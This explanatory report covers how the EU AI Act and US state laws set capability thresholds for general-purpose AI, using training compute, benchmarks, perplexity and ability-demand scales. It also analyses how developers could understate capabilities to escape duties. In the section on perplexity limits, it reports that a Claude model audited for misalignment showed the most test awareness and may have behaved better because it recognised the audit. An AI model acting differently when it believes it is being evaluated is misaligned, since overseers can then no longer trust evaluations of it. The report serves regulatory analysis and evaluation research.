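# Setting a satisfactory-performance threshold for general-purpose AI, and how developers might understate what their systems can do

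## Why the law needs a standard of satisfactory performance

A satisfactory-performance threshold is the minimum measured performance on a task at which a regulator treats an AI model as having a meaningful capability. Regulators need one mainly for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Examples include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the European Union, companies that supply these models have had special duties since August 2025 under the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Suppliers of narrower models do not have those duties, so somebody has to decide which models count as general-purpose, and on what evidence.

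*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of a rudimentary autocomplete program, the kind that guesses the next word of a text message. Such a program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, though it would do so badly. A regulator who counts every task a system could attempt would have to count this program as a report writer, along with much other software that nobody had in mind. The regulator must therefore also ask how well the system does each task. Uuk and Gutierrez, of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, and Tamkin, of Stanford University, called setting a threshold for "satisfactory" performance "a critical, achievable challenge" and warned that developers may misrepresent what their systems can do to avoid scrutiny.

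The challenge arose because the first draft of the Act, from April 2021, tied a system's risk to its intended purpose. A regulator can look up the purpose of a program that sorts job applications, but a system that drafts letters, translates and writes code has no particular purpose. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, settled on a draft definition of such systems as those their provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, translation and question answering. Uuk and colleagues thought this definition might include even linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight line to data.

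Start-ups could not easily tell where they stood either. Liebl and Klein (2022), in *AI Act Impact Survey*, showed an earlier version of the wording to AI start-ups in six EU countries that autumn. Of the 112 that answered the question, 45% said their system was general-purpose, and Uuk and colleagues report that another 13% were not sure. These figures are better evidence about the wording than about how many European start-ups build anything like ChatGPT, because a firm that sold only image recognition could truthfully answer "yes" under that definition. The sample was also small, Liebl and Klein could not establish how well the respondents knew the Act, and the organisations behind the survey were campaigning for lighter rules.

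### Four approaches

While the Act was still under negotiation, Uuk and colleagues compared four ways of telling general-purpose systems from fixed-purpose ones. They wanted any method to be practical (easy to apply, without much uncertainty or burden), flexible (usable for vision, speech and robotics as well as language) and future-proof (able to handle capabilities that do not exist yet).

The simplest approach is to count tasks. The regulator lists distinct tasks, sets a minimum number, and counts how many a system can do. However, the EU had no official list, and specialists would have to keep updating one as new products created new tasks. The count also depends on how finely the list divides the work. One American catalogue of occupational tasks, for example, has separate entries for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them.

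The performance approach measures how well a system does each task, normally with the test sets that AI researchers use to compare models. Such tests exist for text, audio, video and much else, which makes the approach flexible. But many go unused, some are misleading measures of what they target, and policymakers would have to agree on a standard for many tasks. A single metric per task may also be too little. Uuk and colleagues point to HELM, a project for evaluating language models, whose designers argue for several metrics because a system that benefits society has to satisfy several values.

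Adaptability is how easily a system takes on a new task, whether from a few examples in its instructions or from additional training. A face-recognition system adapts poorly because it needs a picture to work and its training limits what else it can recognise. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was more adaptable. Although the game had one purpose, players could use GPT-3's other abilities by typing the right prompts. Adaptability is an incomplete test for general-purpose AI, since some systems without a fixed purpose do not pick up new tasks from examples or additional training.

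Emergence refers to abilities that appear as developers make a system larger. A model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) may fail at tasks that a model of the same design with 100 billion can do. Most of the evidence came from language models. A regulator also cannot reliably tell in advance which systems will develop such abilities. Uuk and colleagues therefore treated observed emergence as a good sign that a system is general-purpose, but accepted that a system without it could be general-purpose too.

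They recommended counting a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any of the four, though they thought the approaches worked best together. This rule makes the classification harder to avoid, because a developer has to keep the system below all four thresholds. But if the number of tasks alone is enough, the autocomplete program counts as general-purpose again. Uuk and colleagues concede that any count of tasks must take performance into account, and the same seems true of the other approaches. Nobody can establish that a system has learned a new task from three examples without deciding how well it must do the task afterwards, and an ability has "emerged" only once performance has passed some level.

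In a 2022 paper for The Future Society, a policy non-profit, Nicolas Moës had already written such a standard into a definition. He proposed defining general-purpose AI systems as those that score "above x%" on an EU standardised testing suite for generality, administered by a European Benchmarking Institute. As a temporary alternative, he proposed covering systems that can foreseeably carry out a broad range of tasks, ten or more for example, from an official EU list without substantial modification. The temporary definition excludes the autocomplete program only if "carry out" means more than "attempt". His preferred definition does exclude it, and a firm could find out whether its system qualifies by taking the test. But that definition requires a test suite, an institution and a value for x, which Moës did not specify.

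### The wording the EU adopted

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. It sets neither a number of tasks nor a minimum score. The definition applies however the supplier brings the model to market, but excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before their release. It mentions large-scale self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting missing pieces of its own training data, but does not require it.

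This definition covers models, whereas Uuk and colleagues wrote about systems. According to *Recital 97*, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components such as a user interface. The argument about performance also applies to models, because the recital bases their definition on generality and the capability to perform tasks competently.

"Distinct tasks" brings the counting problem into the law, because someone must decide when two tasks count as one. "Wide range" requires a number, or at least some account of how varied the tasks must be. "Competently" requires a performance standard, and it does the most to exclude the autocomplete program. Among the proposals that Uuk and colleagues collected, only Moës's preferred definition explicitly named a level of performance.

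The legal phrase "capable of" refers to what a model can do, whereas a test records what the model did on one occasion, under conditions that somebody chose. A high score is good evidence of capability, unless the answers were in the model's training data. A low score is weaker evidence of a lack of capability, because a regulator cannot tell from the score alone whether the model is weak or the test is poor.

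The Act sets no figure for "competently". Uuk (2023), summarising his paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, did not expect the negotiators to settle the matter and looked to the Commission and the European standards bodies to work out the criteria. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) took it up in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They split the definition into measurable parts, chiefly "competently performing" and "wide range/generality", and proposed a way to test each. They also asked that the method be hard to circumvent or manipulate, a requirement absent from the three criteria of 2023. They set no numerical thresholds, and the Commission's own guidelines rely on the amount of computation used to train a model.

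### Benchmarks, elicitation and training compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It resembles the theory part of a driving test, which someone can pass and still drive badly. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that this gap between test results and real performance is much wider for general-purpose AI than for narrow AI. The developer of a narrow system trains it for a known job and can test it on that job using held-back data with known answers. A general-purpose model has no such job, so evaluators test broad abilities like reasoning instead, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The link from those abilities to performance on real tasks is, they write, "often quite tenuous".

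Wang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation and that lawmakers should regulate uses instead. This is a fair objection to singling out any class of models where the harm depends on the use. Writing children's stories and screening tenants raise different worries, even if the same model does both. The objection is less persuasive for duties such as documenting how a model was made, which the developer is best placed to fulfil. Wang and colleagues also argue that model size and computation are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. If the law is going to single out models anyway, that is a reason to measure performance.

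Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A pupil will do better on a maths paper with two hours and a calculator than with ten minutes and no calculator, despite knowing the same mathematics. Even small changes in elicitation can matter for language models. Uuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers improved results by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and how it was tested, so two honest testers can report different scores for the same model.

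Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model trained with far more compute than another will usually be more capable, but the compute figures don't show how capable either model is. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* treats compute as one of the "relevant approximations for model capabilities", and includes in the total the computation used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model later. Compute is useful to a regulator worried about manipulation because giving wrong answers on a test doesn't change how much compute was used to train the model.

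### Two lines, and a reason to stay below them

Besides deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose, a regulator may set a second, higher threshold to pick out the most capable models for extra duties. The EU AI Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This classification depends on "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, regulators are to evaluate these capabilities with appropriate technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", alongside a presumption based on training compute.

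The standard for competence can stay fixed, because a translation that was good enough to use in 2023 is good enough to use now. The threshold for high-impact capabilities is relative to the most advanced models, so it rises as they improve, and a score that put a model among the best last year may not do so today. One benchmark will rarely work for both thresholds. If a test is easy enough to separate an autocomplete program from a competent report writer, every leading model will probably get close to full marks, which makes the test useless for ranking them.

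Crossing either line gives the developer more legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of any general-purpose model must produce technical documentation, information for the firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk do not get those exemptions. They must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce all these duties with fines.

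Developers usually want high scores because customers use them to compare models. But if a high score triggers legal duties, developers also have a reason to want low scores, at least in the results the regulator sees. Under EU procedure, a provider whose model has crossed the compute threshold may argue that it nevertheless lacks high-impact capabilities, and weak test results can support that argument. If the European Commission accepts it, the extra duties end. Honest developers with mediocre models need this procedure, but a developer with a strong model and poor test results could also try to use it.

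Uuk and colleagues feared that developers would "game" the rules by intentionally failing thresholds, whether for the number of tasks or for performance on standardised tests. They gave no examples, and no threshold was in force when they wrote, so they were reasoning from incentives. The wish to stay outside the rules did exist. When Liebl and Klein asked venture capital firms what they would recommend to European AI start-ups, one answered, "Avoid having to deal with this regulation if at all possible." That investor may well have meant lawful means, such as choosing a different product, but a low test score would serve the same purpose, and developers often run the tests themselves.

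## Where the law draws the line today: training compute in place of performance

The European Commission needed a criterion for "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that companies could apply to themselves. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission states that it is not feasible to list precisely the tasks and capabilities that make a model general-purpose. Its criterion instead uses the amount of computation used to train the model and the type of output it produces, with no test of competence.

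### How the EU classifies a model

A model meets the Commission's "indicative criterion" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The number goes back to the Act's preamble, in which lawmakers wrote that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general and competent. Training compute combines both quantities. A common rule of thumb for language models is

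C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. By this formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation in 2025. Its reference examples had included several models below 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and non-profits had trained those purely for research, and the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover. It singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

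The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech. The model meets the criterion because it generates text and its training compute is ten times the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but the Commission would still not count it as general-purpose because transcription is all it can do competently. The guidelines treat models that only sharpen images or only compose songs the same way. Conversely, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

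So the Commission still has to judge competence in exceptional cases, and the guidelines contain little on how to do it. The closest they come to a standard is an example of a sound-effects model that can also produce speech, but can't keep it consistent over a brief conversation. This model is not general-purpose if it only does sound effects well. According to a footnote, the Commission may consider benchmarks in future. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

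For the systemic-risk class, the EU AI Act itself sets the threshold. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would exceed that if trained on the same 17 trillion tokens. The Commission can amend the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, as algorithms and hardware improve. The wording of Article 51 has not changed since it was adopted.

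The European Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains its method. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, because any further training it does on the model adds to the total. The Commission treats another firm that modifies the model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

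A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be placed in the class. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024). These include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Annex XIII also lists benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how readily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The Act therefore includes two of the four approaches that Uuk and colleagues compared, counting tasks and measuring adaptability, but gives no numbers for either.

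### Arguing a model out of the systemic-risk class

Under Article 52, a provider whose model is over the compute threshold can use its notification to argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission's position is that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing. The provider can mostly argue only that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and under the guidelines it should support this with actual or forecast benchmark results.

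Providers benefit from low scores here, and low forecasts are especially hard to check. A provider that notifies before training, as the rules expect, may have little evidence beyond an extrapolation from smaller models. If the finished model turns out stronger, the forecast may still have been an honest mistake.

The procedure makes a misleading case harder to win. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can more plausibly claim that it trained inefficiently and got a mediocre model than one at 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission decides, so a provider can't delay them by submitting a weak argument. If the provider later learns that the Commission accepted its case based on incomplete,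 incorrect or misleading information, it must notify again, and the Commission may reverse the decision.

But most of the evidence still comes from the provider. The guidelines "strongly" advise providers to include other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, its training techniques and the tools it will use. A regulator could use these details to judge whether a low score is believable, so a provider that is understating its model's capability has a reason to say little about them.

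Benchmark results can matter again after the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving new reasons why the model no longer presents systemic risks. A model that was among the best when designated may really have fallen behind by then.

### The American states and the middle powers

California and New York set their compute thresholds ten times higher than the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both apply to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Both states reserve their heaviest requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall into the EU's systemic-risk class but outside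 both state definitions.

New York also requires a frontier model to be a foundation model. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, this is a model trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a range of tasks. The definition doesn't require the model to perform those tasks "competently", as the EU's does, so a developer would gain little by showing that its model does them badly.

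Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as largely consistent with the other two. It adds a mandatory audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as New York's does, but the audit requirement and the requirement that large developers have a safety framework begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to work as a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

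Few other governments have gone this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that influence AI regulation but have no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategy documents, where the exact wording has few consequences. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models, so in most of the twenty a developer has nothing to gain yet from a low score.

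Schwab and colleagues also needed a compute threshold to decide which jurisdictions to include. They applied California's threshold of 10^26 operations to published outside estimates of training compute, which put the models of France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below it. Their selection therefore depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

### The case for compute, and its decay

The best argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when no benchmark can be run. Developers plan large training runs and reserve the machines well in advance, so they can tell a regulator roughly how much compute a model will take. Even a small company can afford the calculation, and it does not depend on anyone's choice of test questions or prompts. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and defends it only as the most suitable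 approach at present.

Outsiders have more trouble determining a model's training compute than developers do. In December 2026, Our World in Data charted compute estimates from Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tracks AI models. The highest was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the models that Epoch considers notable had no estimate, including many of the newest leading models. A regulator that relies on public estimates will therefore have no figure for many of the models it most wants to classify.

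In the same week, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train its models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish warned that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models, and said that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

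backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers later training as well as the initial run. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very strongest models to have used more. Even so, many leading models of 2026 were apparently below the American threshold, like Mistral's and Cohere's. The EU's threshold is lower and also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, so it probably covers more of these models.

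Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic is fairly credible on this point because it is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own products, though claiming superior efficiency also promotes the company.

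Moving the threshold would help only for a while. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most recent gains in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. In his view, compute remains vital to the research behind the model, but much of it goes into experiments that do not count towards any one model's total.

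Meanwhile, the compute used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that rate, it increases tenfold about every 19 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional (false inclusion), and it also misses strong models that efficient developers train with less compute (false exclusion).

Capability also tracks training compute less closely because of what happens after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good results, such as correct solutions to maths problems. This is how developers produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, but longer reasoning can improve a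 model's answers without adding to it, because the computation used to answer is not part of training.

These methods seem to have made a large difference. The best models' scores on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). The timing alone doesn't establish the cause, but a comparison of OpenAI's models suggests the same explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining quality, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

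### Perplexity as a shared measure

Those comparisons became possible in November 2026, when OpenAI published figures on its models' pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use one of these figures, perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of T tokens, the loss L is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

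L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Perplexity = e^L

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. Researchers often report the loss, or "log-perplexity", instead.

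Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his prediction of "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model at 0.732. The limits would restrain development by agreement, without sorting models into legal classes. But a developer close to a limit would have the same reason to make its models look weak as one close to a legal threshold.

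Perplexity has advantages over both compute and benchmarks. It measures the model's performance, so it reflects improvements from more efficient training. It is also harder to max out than an ordinary benchmark, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Two models might predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Davidmanheim objects that this difference alone would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. The problem seems fixable, since researchers can adjust for the number of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a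 third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that pretraining loss cannot reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 lists the figures below from the two companies' charts. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, and the losses are comparable only within each company.

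| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also compares GPT-4o and o3. The two models had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, and Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. With a limit at 0.88, developers could have built o3 but not the weaker GPT-4.5.

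Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the perplexity of its underlying pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that ratio carries over to the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

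Kaplan also objects, according to 机器之心, that a developer can make its pretraining loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers never see or pay for that loss and the finished product can be as good as before. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch blatant cases like this, but are less sure about a company that changes its training method for what may be legitimate reasons.

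Kaplan thinks a combined capability score is safer in this respect, because a developer who wants a low score must either make the product worse or lie about it. That is too optimistic if the developer runs the tests, because it could test the model half-heartedly, report the results accurately and go on selling the same strong product.

The remaining objection is that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by applying more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) was 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan concedes this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit.

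Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit as one of several components. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, add measurements of the finished model, including a combined benchmark score, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

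## Measuring competence by the difficulty of tasks

A regulator needs a list of tasks before it can test whether a model performs "a wide range of distinct tasks". In 2023, Uuk and colleagues found several candidate lists of very different lengths. O*NET, the American catalogue of occupations, had about 19,500 task statements, some as narrow as operating engineering design software. It also had about 300 broader "intermediate work activities", such as analysing data or coaching. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, had 213 tasks, including identifying the legal moves in a chess position.

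O*NET has on average 65 task statements for every intermediate activity, so a minimum of ten tasks, the figure Moës suggested, is much easier to reach by counting task statements than by counting intermediate activities. A program that only translates English into twelve other languages is general-purpose if each language counts as a task, but narrow if translation counts as one task. Tasks can also be merged too far. Under a heading such as "processing text", a chatbot that translates, summarises and writes code does only one task.

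A regulator could require a share of the listed tasks instead of a fixed number, but the result would then depend on what else is on the list. A language model can attempt everything in BIG-bench but hardly any of the manual tasks in O*NET. Uuk and colleagues recommend avoiding overlaps and choosing tasks that are abstract enough to be meaningful but still easy to apply. Following this advice would mean merging O*NET's two entries on economic policies, but it wouldn't settle whether translating into French and translating into Finnish are one task or two.

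### Four abilities in place of a task list

Burden and colleagues avoid the list by testing the abilities that tasks draw on. In their view, a model that performs competently across several distinct abilities is general enough to count as general-purpose. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, ten broad abilities below it and more than seventy narrow ones at the bottom. Tolan and colleagues had built on this theory in 2021 to list fourteen abilities relevant to AI. Burden and colleagues kept four of them:

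- attention and search: finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression: understanding language and putting ideas into words
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples or instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning: working with numbers, rules and premises

The ten abilities they dropped are memory, planning, communication, navigation, vision, hearing, physical movement, emotional self-control, understanding other minds, and judging one's own confidence. They point out that a model can do plenty of demanding mental work without a body, and they concede that other selections could be defended. Leaving out planning is harder to defend now that developers sell models as agents that carry out long jobs on their own. None of the fourteen abilities covers knowledge of a subject, so what a model knows about law or medicine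 doesn't count directly.

The test has to suit the model, so a voice assistant would answer spoken questions. A model that handles several formats needs to show competence in only one. Burden and colleagues also exclude from the start any system that cannot take instructions as text, speech or worked examples.

### How demand levels work

To measure the four abilities, Burden and colleagues recommend ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published it in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The framework's four authors also worked on ADeLe, so they are recommending their own method.

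The method starts by rating every question on 18 dimensions, using scoring guides that Zhou and colleagues wrote. Eleven dimensions are mental abilities, five are fields of knowledge, and two are other features that make a question harder: how unusual it is and how long it takes. Each guide describes levels from 0, where the question requires nothing of that kind, to 5 and above. For most fields of knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. A puzzle about overlapping groups of As, Bs and Cs might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

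Rating thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so OpenAI's GPT-4o did it. The resulting set has 16,108 questions from 20 published benchmarks. About a third come from MMLU-Pro, a broad test covering subjects from law to physics, according to the list on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* page. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 questions, then discussed their differences. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually accept 0.7.

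Next, the tester runs a model on all the questions and works out its success rate at each level of each dimension. If a question demands level 2 of logical reasoning but level 5 of chemistry, a failure says little about logic. So at each level the tester keeps only the questions that demand no more than that level on every other dimension, and then fits a curve to the results:

P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(s × (d − a)))

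where P(d) is the chance of success at demand level d, s is the steepness of the curve, and a is the level at which the chance is exactly 50%. That level is the model's ability score.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4.0 and a steepness of 1.5. It will answer about 95% of level-2 questions correctly, 82% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 18% at level 5. The ability score is the level at which the model gets half the questions wrong, a convention from psychological testing that goes back to the 1930s. A regulator who thinks competence means succeeding four times out of five would rate the same model at about 3.1.

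The ratings do seem to reflect real differences in what questions demand. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict, from the ratings alone, whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. They measured its accuracy by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, where guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks and 0.75 on benchmarks left out of its training. A language model trained on the text of the questions scored 0.84 and 0.69. The demand ratings transfer better to new material, though a score of 0.75 still leaves many wrong predictions.

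The first of the method's two weaknesses for classifying models is that it barely tests writing. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones, because automatic graders mark those unreliably. In a chart from the ADeLe Team, the curve for verbal expression is based on only about 290 questions, with a single question at one of the levels. The autocomplete program that writes bad reports would fail this test, but its failure would have little to do with the quality of its reports.

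The filter's other weakness is that it doesn't fully separate the dimensions, so a real weakness in one area can lower a score in another. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at natural science. The model fails a question that demands level 4 mathematics and level 3 natural science because it lacks some scientific fact. The method records the failure under mathematics and drops the question from the natural-science score.

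### Why not average accuracy?

A simpler test would set a minimum percentage of correct answers. Burden and colleagues reject this because the percentage depends on how hard the questions are. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 62% on average on questions that test knowledge of natural science and had an ability of 4.3. If a tester repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

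Whoever chooses the questions can raise or lower a model's average score without changing the model, which matters to a regulator who suspects understatement. An ability score is much less sensitive to the mix of questions. It also doesn't change when other developers release new models, unlike scores that researchers derive from a whole group of models with methods such as principal component analysis.

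Guessing is another problem with averages. A model that guesses at random may get 45% on one benchmark and 33% on another, so a score of 50% is a different achievement on each. Subtracting a baseline doesn't fully solve this, since a ten-point gain over a baseline of 90% is much more impressive than the same gain over 30%.

Comparing the model with the average person does not help much either. Suppose people average 50% on two benchmarks, and a model gets 37.5% on both, which is three-quarters of the human average. On the first benchmark, every person scores exactly 50%, so the model is worse than everybody. On the second, people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the model beats more than a third of them. Burden and colleagues therefore conclude that a regulator needs to know how human performance is distributed.

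### Tying the levels to people

They therefore propose to express each demand level as the share of people who can answer its questions. A legislator can understand "one person in a thousand" more easily than "level 3".

Published conversions from difficulty level to the share of people who succeed differ. Burden and colleagues write that one person in 10^l succeeds at level l, which is one in 10,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues give a rule of thumb of one in 10^(l−1), which is one in 1,000 at the same level. A law that set a threshold of 4.0 would have to specify which conversion applies, because the two standards differ by a factor of ten.

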